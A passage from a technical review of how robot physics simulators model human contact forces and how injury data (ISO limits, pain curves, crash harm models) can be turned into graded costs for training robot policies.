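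Coarse steps affect the HIC even more because of its exponent. If the simulator spreads a 5 ms blow at 50 g over one 16.7 ms step, the HIC falls from 88 to about 15.

### How physics engines calculate contact forces

Shorter steps do not solve the problem if the simulated contact is too soft. Robotics engines use different approximations to keep contact calculations fast and stable. Bullet, the engine behind ContactRL's simulator, treats contact as rigid. Drake models it as a spring and damper. MuJoCo, which is popular in reinforcement learning, starts from rigid contact and softens it.

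MuJoCo's main softness setting is a time constant, roughly the time the engine takes to push overlapping bodies apart. At the default of 20 ms, the gripper and hand in the example would initially slow relative to each other at about 80 m/s². Multiplying this by the reduced mass gives a peak force of about 26 N, roughly a fifth of the peak in the two-mass model. Contact would last about 40 ms instead of 6.5 ms. To match the ISO stiffness, the time constant must be about 2 ms. MuJoCo requires the time constant to be at least twice the time step, so the simulator would need at least 1,000 steps per second.

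The stiffness in these settings depends on the inertia of the bodies in contact as well as on the tissue. Genesis, another engine, follows MuJoCo's convention of scaling stiffness by inertia so that light and heavy bodies respond consistently, according to its documentation, *Rigid constraint model*. This helps keep the simulation stable, but real skin does not stiffen because a heavier robot touches it. If a designer tuned the contact for the free hand in the example, the same setting would make the tissue almost three times too stiff when the hand was fixed in place. MuJoCo also lets users enter stiffness and damping directly, and recommends this format for fitting a model to measurements, but the designer still has to convert the tissue stiffness using the reduced mass of each contact.

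A user may not notice that these defaults are active. Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* explains that Newton, a third engine, uses MuJoCo's 0.02-second default unless the user sets both stiffness and damping to positive values.

A simulator can also reproduce the motion after an impact without reproducing the force. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compared three engines with recordings of 550 tosses of an acrylic cube onto a wooden table. The average position error was 14% of the cube's width in Drake, 15% in Bullet and 25% in MuJoCo. MuJoCo produced longer contacts with lower peak forces. The paper also tested Drake and MuJoCo on 22 jumps by a two-legged robot and found that a wide range of contact settings reproduced the motion well.

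Acosta and colleagues concluded that users do not need to tune contact settings extensively. That conclusion is reasonable for designing a walking controller, but not for predicting injuries. In the two-mass model, making the contact four times stiffer doubles the peak force without changing the speeds after the rebound. A simulator that passes a motion test could therefore get forces wrong by a factor of two or more.

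### False forces in SafeFall

Physics engines can also calculate very large forces when no real collision has occurred. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu et al., 2025) trained the Unitree G1 humanoid robot to damage itself less when it falls. The reward penalized contact forces, weighted 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for parts such as the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for sturdier parts such as the torso.

In the detailed simulation, the collision shapes of neighboring links overlapped slightly, although the real parts fit together. To separate the links, the physics engine calculated "enormous, non-physical" forces, which distorted the reward. The team therefore ignored contact forces between neighboring links, whatever their size, and penalized the forces inside the joints instead. Capping all large forces would have been simpler, but would also have removed differences between the hard impacts that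 the policy had to learn to avoid.

In simulation, the policy trained with the filtered reward reduced the average peak contact force from 3,138 N to 1,279 N (59%) compared with a robot that goes limp as it falls. It reduced the peak impulse by only 18%. On the real robot, motion capture showed a 22% reduction in impulse measured over 100 ms. The simulated impulse covered a single time step, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The real test supports a modest reduction in impulse but does not confirm the larger reduction in force.

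Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also penalized contact forces on a G1. They trained the policy in Isaac Gym, which can run thousands of simulations in parallel, then examined its behavior in MuJoCo, citing that engine's "better physics accuracy". They scored damage by averaging the highest readings instead of using only the highest. This reduces the effect of one false spike, but it can also understate a real impact that lasts for only one reading.

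An injury cost could have the same problem when a robot hits a person. At 0.80 m/s and 60 steps per second, a gripper moves 13 mm per step, so it could be well inside a simulated hand before the engine detects the contact. The force that separates them would then depend partly on where the gripper happened to be at the end of the step.

### What each injury metric needs

The table lists the properties that a simulator needs to model and the metrics that become unreliable without them:

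| Property | Typical error | Metrics affected |
|---|---|---|
| Time resolution | The engine averages a short impact over a long step | Peak force, pressure, HIC |
| Tissue stiffness and damping | The motion is right but the force is wrong | Peak force, HIC, chest compression |
| Effective mass of the body part | The body part recoils too easily or not enough | Transferred energy, peak force, HIC |
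| The robot's own inertia | The robot acts too light or too heavy | Kinetic and transferred energy, peak force |
| Joint flexibility and motor response | The robot pushes too hard or too little after first contact | Clamping force, chest compression |
| Contact area | A screwdriver has the same effect as a flat palm | Pressure, energy density, risk of cuts |
| Support behind the body | A trapped hand moves away freely | Clamping force, transferred energy |
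| Body region | The cost uses the wrong limit | Every metric with regional limits |

A simulator must model the damping of tissue as well as its stiffness. A simple spring fitted to Fraunhofer's pressing test on the thigh would give only 68 N at the depth reached during impact, about 44% below the measured impact force.

Gearing makes the motors a large part of a robot's inertia. A gear ratio of 100 multiplies the inertia of a motor's rotor by 10,000 at the joint. Acosta and colleagues excluded Bullet from the jumping tests because it did not natively model this effect. An arm simulated without it could behave as if it were too light in a collision, so its energy and force would be too low.

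Flexible joints complicate the modeling of effective mass because they partly separate the motor from the arm during a short impact. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) models a drive as a motor mass and a load mass joined by a spring. In a blow lasting a few milliseconds, a soft joint has little time to transmit the motor's inertia. If the robot keeps pushing, the motor can add both inertia and torque. Zanella and colleagues include joint elasticity and the control method among the factors that determine effective mass.

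The DLR tests showed that the motors' response has little effect on the HIC in a fast, free impact, but it matters far more in clamping. The simulated motors need the same torque limits as the real ones, and the simulated robot has to detect the collision and brake after a realistic delay.

Contact area is harder to add. MuJoCo represents each contact as a point, so it calculates a force but not the area over which the force acts. Users can enter a contact patch's diameter to calculate friction, but MuJoCo does not derive that diameter from the tool's shape and the skin's softness. *A Virtual Pressure and Force Sensor for Safety Evaluation* uses a more detailed model, in which a 20 mm cylinder presses into a 4 mm layer of silicone rubber that represents skin over a rigid, fixed bone. To save computing time, the model calculates only a quarter of the symmetrical contact. A training simulator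 could instead label each surface of a tool as blunt, edged or pointed and use limits measured for that shape.

To model clamping, a simulator must compute contact between the person's body and the surface behind it. In *Physically Plausible Full-Body Hand-Object Interaction Synthesis* (2023), a simulated person grasps objects from a table, but all collisions between the person and the table are disabled, so a robot could not clamp the person's hand against it. According to the paper, Isaac Gym also gave only the net contact force on each body, not where the force came from. If a gripper and a table each pressed on a hand with 200 N from opposite sides, the net force would be close to zero. A cost for clamping therefore needs the force from each contact separately.

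### People in robot simulators

Most simulated people are designed to look and move realistically, not to respond realistically to a blow. *Habitat 3.0* (2023), a simulator of homes shared by people and robots, uses a jointed skeleton for collisions. The visible skin gets its shapes from SMPL-X, a widely used model of the human body's surface, and follows the skeleton without affecting the physics.

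*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) uses Habitat 3.0 to test whether AI models can recognize collisions in images. Its recordings label each step with whether the robot is touching the person and whether it is touching the surroundings. These labels are enough for a recognition test, but they include no force from which to calculate an injury metric.

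*Half-Physics* (2025) models the person as 55 rigid parts that follow a prescribed motion, while objects obey physical laws. This method keeps the person's movements close to the original recording, but it is unsuitable for measuring impacts. If the struck hand stays on its path regardless of what hits it, it responds like a clamped hand, which would raise the peak force in the worked example to about 210 N.

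*CISyn* (2026) instead simulates people as limp ragdolls in Genesis. Each has 52 joints, and gravity, collisions and joint limits determine its motion. The ragdolls can recoil, but they cannot brace themselves or pull away. The simulation doesn't need muscle forces because its purpose is to produce training images of people in close contact. It disables collisions between some parts of the same body to avoid artifacts similar to those in SafeFall.

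The mass of each simulated part also needs checking. *Physically Plausible Full-Body Hand-Object Interaction Synthesis* calculates it from the part's volume and a constant density, which is a sensible way to estimate anatomical mass but not effective mass. A designer could check the effective mass by giving the simulated hand a known impulse and measuring how fast it moves away.

Rigid parts can also be too large to show which region the robot hit. A simulator that treats the head as one part needs to record the exact contact point to distinguish an impact on the fragile upper jaw from one on the much stronger forehead.

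The bathing benchmark in *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* uses a more realistic body, with soft tissue over parts of a jointed skeleton, although the fingers and head may remain rigid. Its force limits are 35% of Fraunhofer's pain limits, or 35 N for the arm and 21 N for the abdomen. One controller completed 72.9% of trials, but only 56.4% when success also required staying within these limits.

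### Finite-element body models

Car engineers use much more detailed finite-element models of the body, which divide bones and soft tissue into small pieces and calculate how each one deforms. *Development and Validation of Dummies and Human Models Used in Crash Test* describes an early version of Toyota's body model THUMS, which had 83,500 pieces. Ligaments connect its bones, so it needs no mechanical joints. Researchers compared its response with tests on cadavers and used it to reproduce fractures and torn ligaments from real accidents. A later version added individual organs.

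A deformable model of the human body can calculate where a rib bends or how deeply a blow compresses the chest, which a rigid-body model cannot. It can also spread a contact over a realistic area. But these advantages are greatest for severe injuries, because the cadaver tests used to validate such models cannot measure pain and provide little data on bruising.

These models take too much computation for ordinary reinforcement learning. Crash simulations typically need steps of about a microsecond, because a pressure wave must not cross a whole piece within one step. A 100 ms collision therefore takes about 100,000 steps, each updating tens of thousands of pieces. A rigid-body simulator running at 1,000 steps per simulated second needs only 100 steps for the same collision. Even in car safety research, *Reconstructing Real-World Vehicle Side-Impact Accidents to Computationally Investigate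 Far-Side Occupant Injury Risk* reduced its car model mainly to the parts the occupant could touch, to limit computation.

It would be more practical to run the detailed model in advance on a limited set of impacts and use the results to set the stiffness, damping and effective masses in a faster simulator. That simulator would still need testing on other impacts, because a simple model fitted to one set may be wrong outside it.

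### Testing a simulator against real impacts

Before using simulated injury metrics in training, a team should check that its simulator reproduces published collision tests. The easiest check, which needs no experiment, is to simulate the two masses and spring from the worked example and see whether the contact lasts 6.5 ms and the force peaks at 125 N. Halving the time step should barely change the result.

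Tests on dummies, volunteers, pig tissue and force sensors can then check the other parts of the simulation:

| Published test | What it checks | Result to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| DLR's 2,350 kg robot against a test head | Free head impacts | HIC of 135 at 2.9 m/s and 246 at 3.7 m/s |
| Fraunhofer's presses and blows to the thigh | Tissue damping | 66 N at 36 mm when pressed, 122 N at 37 mm when struck |
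| Kirschner and colleagues' pendulums with pig feet | Recoil of the hand and arm | Motion of each pendulum after impact |
| Kirschner and colleagues' four arms against a fixed sensor | Robot inertia and braking | 228 to 427 N, depending on the robot and its position |

The team should fit the simulator's settings to some of these measurements and test it on others. Otherwise, errors in the settings might offset each other, such as tissue that is too soft and a robot that is too heavy. The test speeds should also cover the range the policy will encounter in training, since a simulator that is accurate at 0.5 m/s may not be accurate at 3 m/s.

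A sensor that samples too slowly can underestimate the peak force. In a 6.5 ms impact like the worked example, the 300 readings per second that Kirschner and colleagues took in the glancing pig tests could have underestimated the peak by up to 30%. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* used a device that takes 1,000 readings per second, which would underestimate the same peak by at most about 3%, but the device starts recording only once the force reaches 20 N. For a fair comparison, the team should sample the simulated force the same way the real sensor did.

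The swing of a pendulum without a force sensor shows how much momentum the pendulum received, but calculating the average force also requires the contact time. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) estimated forces this way using several assumed contact times, and states that the method underestimates the real force. In separate slow-contact tests, a certified sensor measured an average of 98 N, whereas the paper's two models predicted 175 N and 210 N. These predictions erred on the side of safety, but a cost based on them would penalize the robot for about twice the force it applied.

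No study appears to have tested a simulator for training robot policies against this range of human impact data. Acosta and colleagues used real impacts in their cube and robot experiments, but they included no human body and compared motion, not contact force. Car engineers have tested THUMS against cadaver data, but THUMS is too slow for training policies.

The bathing benchmark comes closest. Researchers pushed a robot arm into the forearm and abdomen of a medical manikin, measured the force at each depth, and adjusted the simulated tissue to match. The simulated and measured force curves agree well enough to support comparisons of gentle pushing. But the researchers checked the simulator against the same kind of slow pushes they used to tune it, and they reused the forearm settings for the upper arm without a separate test. They did not measure how the manikin recovered after a push or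 how much energy it absorbed, so the results do not show how accurately the simulated body would respond to a fast blow. The manikin's surface may also differ from human tissue.

A simulator that fails the force tests can still be useful if its speeds and effective masses are accurate. A designer can read them just before contact and calculate the transferred energy with the ISO formula, without relying on the engine's contact force. This avoids the problem of short impacts, but it does not cover clamping that continues after first contact.

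## Building a graded cost from injury data

Even if a simulator gets speeds, effective masses and forces right, a designer has to reduce each collision to one number. The metric the designer chooses determines which collision the policy is trained most strongly to avoid.

### Three collisions ranked by different metrics

Take a robot arm with an effective mass of 4 kg and a blunt surface. It hits a free forearm at 1.0 m/s, a clamped hand at 0.3 m/s and a free face at 0.3 m/s. In the ISO values that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce, the forearm has an effective mass of 2 kg and a stiffness of 40,000 N/m. The two-mass model then gives its reduced mass, transferred energy and peak force:

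$$\mu=\frac{4\times2}{4+2}\approx1.33\ \text{kg},\qquad E=\tfrac12\mu v^2\approx0.67\ \text{J},\qquad F=v\sqrt{k\mu}=1.0\sqrt{40{,}000\times1.33}\approx231\ \text{N}$$

The hand and face both have a stiffness of 75,000 N/m. The face has an effective mass of 4.4 kg. The clamped hand cannot recoil, so its reduced mass is the robot's full 4 kg.

| Collision | Reduced mass | Transferred energy | Peak force | Force limit | Force ÷ limit |
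|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free forearm, 1.0 m/s | 1.33 kg | 0.67 J | 231 N | 320 N | 0.72 |
| Clamped hand, 0.3 m/s | 4.00 kg | 0.18 J | 164 N | 140 N | 1.17 |
| Free face, 0.3 m/s | 2.10 kg | 0.09 J | 119 N | 65 N | 1.83 |

The forearm blow is the worst by energy or peak force, and the face blow is the mildest. Dividing each force by its limit reverses the order. Dividing each energy by its limit does the same but with wider gaps (0.52 for the forearm, 1.38 for the middle blow and 3.35 for the face), because energy rises with the square of force. The HIC would be about 0.09 for the face blow and zero for the other two, which do not move the head.

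The reversed order depends on which limits apply. The forearm's 320 N is the doubled limit for brief contact, while the hand's 140 N is the limit for pressing. Kirschner and colleagues found that the specification is ambiguous about brief blows to a clamped body part. Doubling the hand's limit to 280 N would lower its ratio to 0.59, below the forearm's. If the designer also doubled the face's limit, as the 2024 draft standard appears to do, the face's ratio would be 0.91 and none of the three collisions would exceed its limit.

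### Raw force, excess force and probability of injury

The simplest graded cost is the peak force, $c=F$. It needs no injury data, but it treats 100 N on the face and 100 N on the thigh as equally bad.

A cost on the excess needs one limit for each body region and type of contact:

$$c=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{F}{F_{\max}}-1\right)$$

A cost based on probabilities needs much more:

$$c=\sum_j s_j\,P_j(F),\qquad P_j(F)=\frac{1}{1+(m_j/F)^{k_j}}$$

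Each $j$ is an outcome, such as pain or a fracture, and $P_j$ is the probability that a blow of force $F$ causes it. The curve for $P_j$ has the same log-logistic form as the pain curves from the volunteer studies, with median threshold $m_j$ and steepness $k_j$. The weight $s_j$ expresses how bad the outcome is. The designer therefore needs a curve for every outcome and body region, and also has to choose the weights, because experiments can't determine them.

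Fraunhofer's volunteer data provide the pain curves for these three collisions, assuming a padded surface and a workforce that is 70% male. The median thresholds are about 138 N for the forearm muscle, 191 N for the back of the hand and 49 N for the chewing muscle. With a weight of 1 for pain and no other outcomes, the costs are:

| Collision | Raw force | Excess over the limit | Probability of pain |
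|---|---|---|---|
| Free forearm | 231 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Clamped hand | 164 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Free face | 119 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The forearm blow would hurt almost as many people as the face blow, even though it is within its ISO limit. The hand blow exceeds its limit but would hurt only about a third of people if the robot retreats at once. If the robot kept pressing with the same force, it would hurt about 82%, based on Fraunhofer's pressing data. The excess cost and the pain cost disagree because the ISO force limits come from a literature survey, and the limit for brief forearm contact is far higher than the volunteer data support.

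Because the pain curve flattens at high forces, the cost also needs a curve for worse outcomes, such as fractures. Suppose half of all upper jaws break at 660 N, the DLR team's figure. If we assume that the fracture curve has a steepness of 6 and that a fracture adds 100 times the cost of pain, the total cost is about 1 at 119 N, 6 at 400 N and 77 at 800 N. Most of that increase comes from the assumed steepness and weight rather than from measurements.

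### Injury curves in automated driving

Car researchers have gone further than roboticists in using injury curves, because they can fit them to records of real accidents. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) fitted a logistic curve to crashes in the German GIDAS database. The probability of a severe or fatal injury was above 20% at an impact speed of 20 km/h and almost 80% at 60 km/h. A logistic curve through exactly 20% and 80% at those speeds would give about 6% at zero speed. If a robot's cost had this shape, resting its hand on someone's shoulder would count as a small risk of serious injury. The log-logistic curve avoids this because it is zero at zero force.

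Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, put such a curve into a planner, a program that compares many possible paths and picks the one with the lowest cost. For each path and each road user, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause. It calculates the harm $H$ to person A, hit by vehicle B, from A's change in speed:

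$$\Delta v_A=\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}\,v_{\text{rel}},\qquad H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v_A-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Here $H$ is the probability that A's worst injury is AIS level 3 or above, and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the relative speed. The team fitted the constants to US accident records, with separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles.

The planner's cost combines the average risk, the differences in risk between people, and the worst possible harm regardless of its probability. The team compared it in 2,000 simulated scenarios with a selfish planner, which protected only its own car. The 100 highest risks for each group were clearly lower with the new planner for pedestrians, cyclists and other road users, and similar for the car itself. Total harm to other road users in the simulated accidents was similar under both planners, so the accidents support the new planner less strongly.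 Accidents were rare, and the simulated road users did not react to the car.

The change in speed in this formula is the same as the shared speed at greatest compression in the ISO derivation. It is a poor measure for robots because a cost based on this car-crash formula would rate crushing a hand against a table as harmless. The change in speed would be 0.67 m/s for the forearm, 0.14 m/s for the face and zero for the clamped hand, which cannot move.

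Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the same harm curve to train a policy. They ran constrained reinforcement learning on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested the results on 75 others:

| Training method | Average risk to other road users |
|---|---|
| No injury cost | 0.398 |
| Injury cost as a fixed penalty | 0.158 |
| Injury cost with a budget of 0.6 | 0.165 |
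| The same budget, with extra practice on rare dangerous moments | 0.071 |

The policy with no injury cost already received a fixed penalty for every collision, so the comparison supports adding a graded cost to the fixed penalty. It does not show whether the policy learned from the severity of possible collisions or from forecasts of when they might happen. The constraint alone did no better than a fixed penalty. The cost was close to zero for most of training, so the policy needed to revisit the rare moments when it was high. The test also used the same risk formula as training, which favors policies trained on it.

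The third example concerns crashes that a car can no longer avoid. In *Human injury-based safety decision of automated vehicles*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained a model on past crashes to predict the probability of four levels of injury to the driver. Their algorithm multiplies each probability by a severity weight, adds up the results and picks the steering and braking with the lowest total. The team replayed 200 real crashes, with the algorithm taking control half a second before impact. The most basic version reduced the injury score by 2% to 76% compared with the human driver, with a median reduction of 29.4%. When the cars could also coordinate, they avoided more than half of the crashes.

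*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) uses a simpler cost, which scales the collision penalty with the car's speed at impact as a fraction of its top speed. This cost needs no injury data, but it would again rank the forearm blow as the worst of the three robot collisions.

### Injury limits as delays

Robot planners have mostly used the ISO limits instead of injury curves. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) uses the limits to calculate an expected delay, which it adds to the path's cost. The delay arises because the safety system slows the robot down when it moves towards a person faster than the permitted speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the same idea to choose new paths while the robot is moving.

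In the two-mass model, force is proportional to speed, so the slowdown factor equals the ratio of force to limit. A stretch of motion that takes one second at 0.3 m/s would take 1.83 seconds near a face and 1.17 seconds near a clamped hand. Both parts of the cost are in seconds, so the designer does not have to decide how many seconds of delay are equivalent to a bruise. This works well for a robot with a reliable speed limiter, but contacts within the limit add nothing to the cost, including the painful forearm blow.

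### What a graded cost can teach

The best reason to use a graded cost is that it distinguishes a light touch from a hard blow, which matters most for a robot that has to touch people, for example to dress or wash them.

Injury units also keep their meaning across tasks. A 10% chance of pain means the same whether a robot is handing someone an object or bathing them, whereas a reward of 40 points in ContactRL has no meaning outside that system. Researchers already use a similar common scale for damage to objects. According to Fan and colleagues, the benchmark OopsieVerse converts impacts, heat and spills into a single health score from 0 to 100 for each object.

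A graded cost also lets the policy learn from mild events. Fractures should be too rare in training for the policy to learn much from them. Light bumps are more common, and the policy can learn from them that force rises with speed and effective mass. Costs based on predicted risk, like those in the driving studies, can also penalize near misses.

### Limits that do not measure severity

A ratio to a limit does not measure severity. The ratio of 0.72 for the forearm corresponds to a 93% chance of pain, while the ratio of 1.17 for the hand corresponds to a 36% chance. Training a policy on the excess over the limit would therefore favor swinging away from someone's hand and into their forearm, even though this would hurt more people.

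Stricter limits than ISO's would close this loophole. If the limit were the force at which 5% of people feel pain, it would be about 76 N for the forearm, 89 N for the hand and 21 N for the face, based on Fraunhofer's curves. The ratios would be 3.0, 1.9 and 5.7, so all three blows would incur a cost and the forearm would rank above the hand. But the estimate for the face comes from tests on only 20 volunteers, so 5% is one person. Such strict limits could also discourage a bathing robot from pressing hard enough to clean.

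Data are sparse where severity starts to matter, between a bruise and a serious injury. This range includes broken fingers and deep cuts, which are among the injuries a robot arm is most likely to cause. The pendulum tests on pig feet come closest to giving probabilities for several kinds of injury. In these tests, Kirschner and colleagues mapped how often each injury occurred at different speeds and masses. Skin cuts were common enough to show how the risk rises with speed, but tendon and bone injuries were not. None occurred below 1 m/s, and with every shape, fewer than 5% of all impacts up to 2 m/s caused one, which is too few for a reliable curve. The curve that Geisslinger's team used does not cover this range either, because it starts at serious injuries.

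### Harm that the cost leaves out

A policy may also move harm to people or body parts that the cost does not cover. Wang and colleagues' algorithm predicts injuries to drivers and assumes no one else is in the car. In one crash on the passenger's side, it halved the overlap between the vehicles, which moved the impact further from the driver. That choice was right given the assumption, but someone in the passenger seat might have been worse off.

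*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) retrained three driving systems without any penalty for hitting pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. The worst system hit such road users about 608 times during training. The test was deliberately extreme, and it shows neglect of these road users rather than a shift of harm from one group to another. The equivalent for a robot would be a cost that covers the 29 standard body sites but leaves out the eyes and throat. The designer could give every uncovered region the strictest available limit, so that missing data never lower the cost of a contact.

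### Many bumps or one fracture

If a fracture is assigned 100 times the cost of a painful bump, a bump in every run and a fracture in one run out of 100 count equally against a limit on average cost.

A risk-sensitive constraint limits the average cost of the worst runs instead of all runs. With a cost of 1 per bump, the average cost of the worst 1% of runs would be 1 for the policy that bumps people and 100 for the one that breaks bones. A limit of 2 would rule out the policy that breaks bones. But if that policy caused only one fracture in 100,000 runs, it would pass, because its average over the worst 1% would be 0.1.

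For very rare injuries, a separate cap on the probability of each severity level works better, because avoiding bumps cannot make up for a fracture. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) sets its acceptance criteria this way. It counts an event if at least one person suffers an injury of a given severity or worse. If a collision gives two people probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of such an injury, the probability of a counted event is $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$.

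Checking such a cap takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a policy breaks a bone in fewer than one run in 100,000, a team would need about 300,000 runs without a fracture. A fast simulator can run that many, but the result depends on the accuracy of its contact forces and the fracture curve. The robot would still need a limit enforced by its controller.

The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues uses a softer cap. It rejects any path above a maximum acceptable risk as long as a safer one exists. If every path exceeds the maximum, it minimizes risk alone, without weighing travel time or comfort. A robot policy could follow the same rule by stopping its task whenever finishing would carry a high risk of injury.

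### How much pain a completed task is worth

Adding a reward and an injury cost together determines how much pain the reward can offset. If finishing a task earns 1 point and causing pain loses 10, the policy gains by finishing whenever the chance of pain is below 10%. In ContactRL, the reward for reaching the object offsets the penalty for a blow to the palm of up to about 300 N. That figure follows from weights the team picked to make the training work, and nobody chose it as an acceptable amount of pain.

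Some people will object to weighing pain against benefits at all, particularly when one person bears the pain and another benefits. For example, a factory owner gains from faster work that bruises the worker beside the robot. A person who asks a robot for help with dressing also receives the benefit, and can say how much discomfort is acceptable.

However, designers still trade injury risk against a robot's usefulness even if the formula doesn't state how much weight each gets. Zanella and colleagues remark that a robot could meet the safety standards by staying switched off, so anyone who switches it on accepts some risk in return for its work. Geisslinger's team makes the same point about speed limits, which already balance risk against the flow of traffic. Stating the weights lets others see and dispute them.

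A budget is easier to discuss than a penalty weight. Workers and employers could debate whether one painful contact in 10,000 tasks is acceptable, but few people could judge a weight of 10. Once the budget is set, the algorithm finds the weight, which shows how much reward the policy would give up for a slightly stricter budget. But a budget that covers several kinds of injury still needs weights to compare them. Wang and colleagues derived theirs from the distribution of injuries in a US crash database. This avoids an explicit moral judgment, but how often an injury occurs doesn't determine how bad it is.

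Geisslinger's team left its weights to be settled by social consensus and used equal ones for its tests. Surveys could help set the weights, but they would have to ask about injuries as well as deaths. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, asked people to program a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but their choices also depended on the risk of injury. Similar studies would be needed for bruises and cuts from robots, since people may have quite different views about them.

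### People who are easier to hurt

A single injury curve also assigns everyone the same risk from the same blow. If a frail person's pain thresholds were half those of the volunteers, the blow to the clamped hand would have an 89% chance of causing that person pain, instead of 36%. A policy trained on the volunteers' curve would still move equally fast near a frail person and a volunteer, because the curve gives a 36% chance for both.

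Driving researchers disagree about whether injury models should include personal differences such as age. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) lists age, vehicle type and vehicle speed among the main influences on pedestrian injuries, but models only speed. Geisslinger's team deliberately excluded age and gender, in line with ethics committees' requirements. Wang and colleagues included the characteristics of the car's occupants in their model because these affect the injury.

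The case for leaving out age is strongest when a machine has to choose whom to hit. A planner that accounted for older people's worse injuries might steer towards a younger person, who would bear more risk because of their age. When a care robot is alone with one frail person, slowing down for them puts nobody else at risk, so using a lower threshold seems right, provided that the person agrees to the robot having this information.

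If several people are in the room, the designer could apply the frailest person's curve to everyone. The cost would then not favor moving closer to sturdier people, but the robot would work more slowly for everyone.
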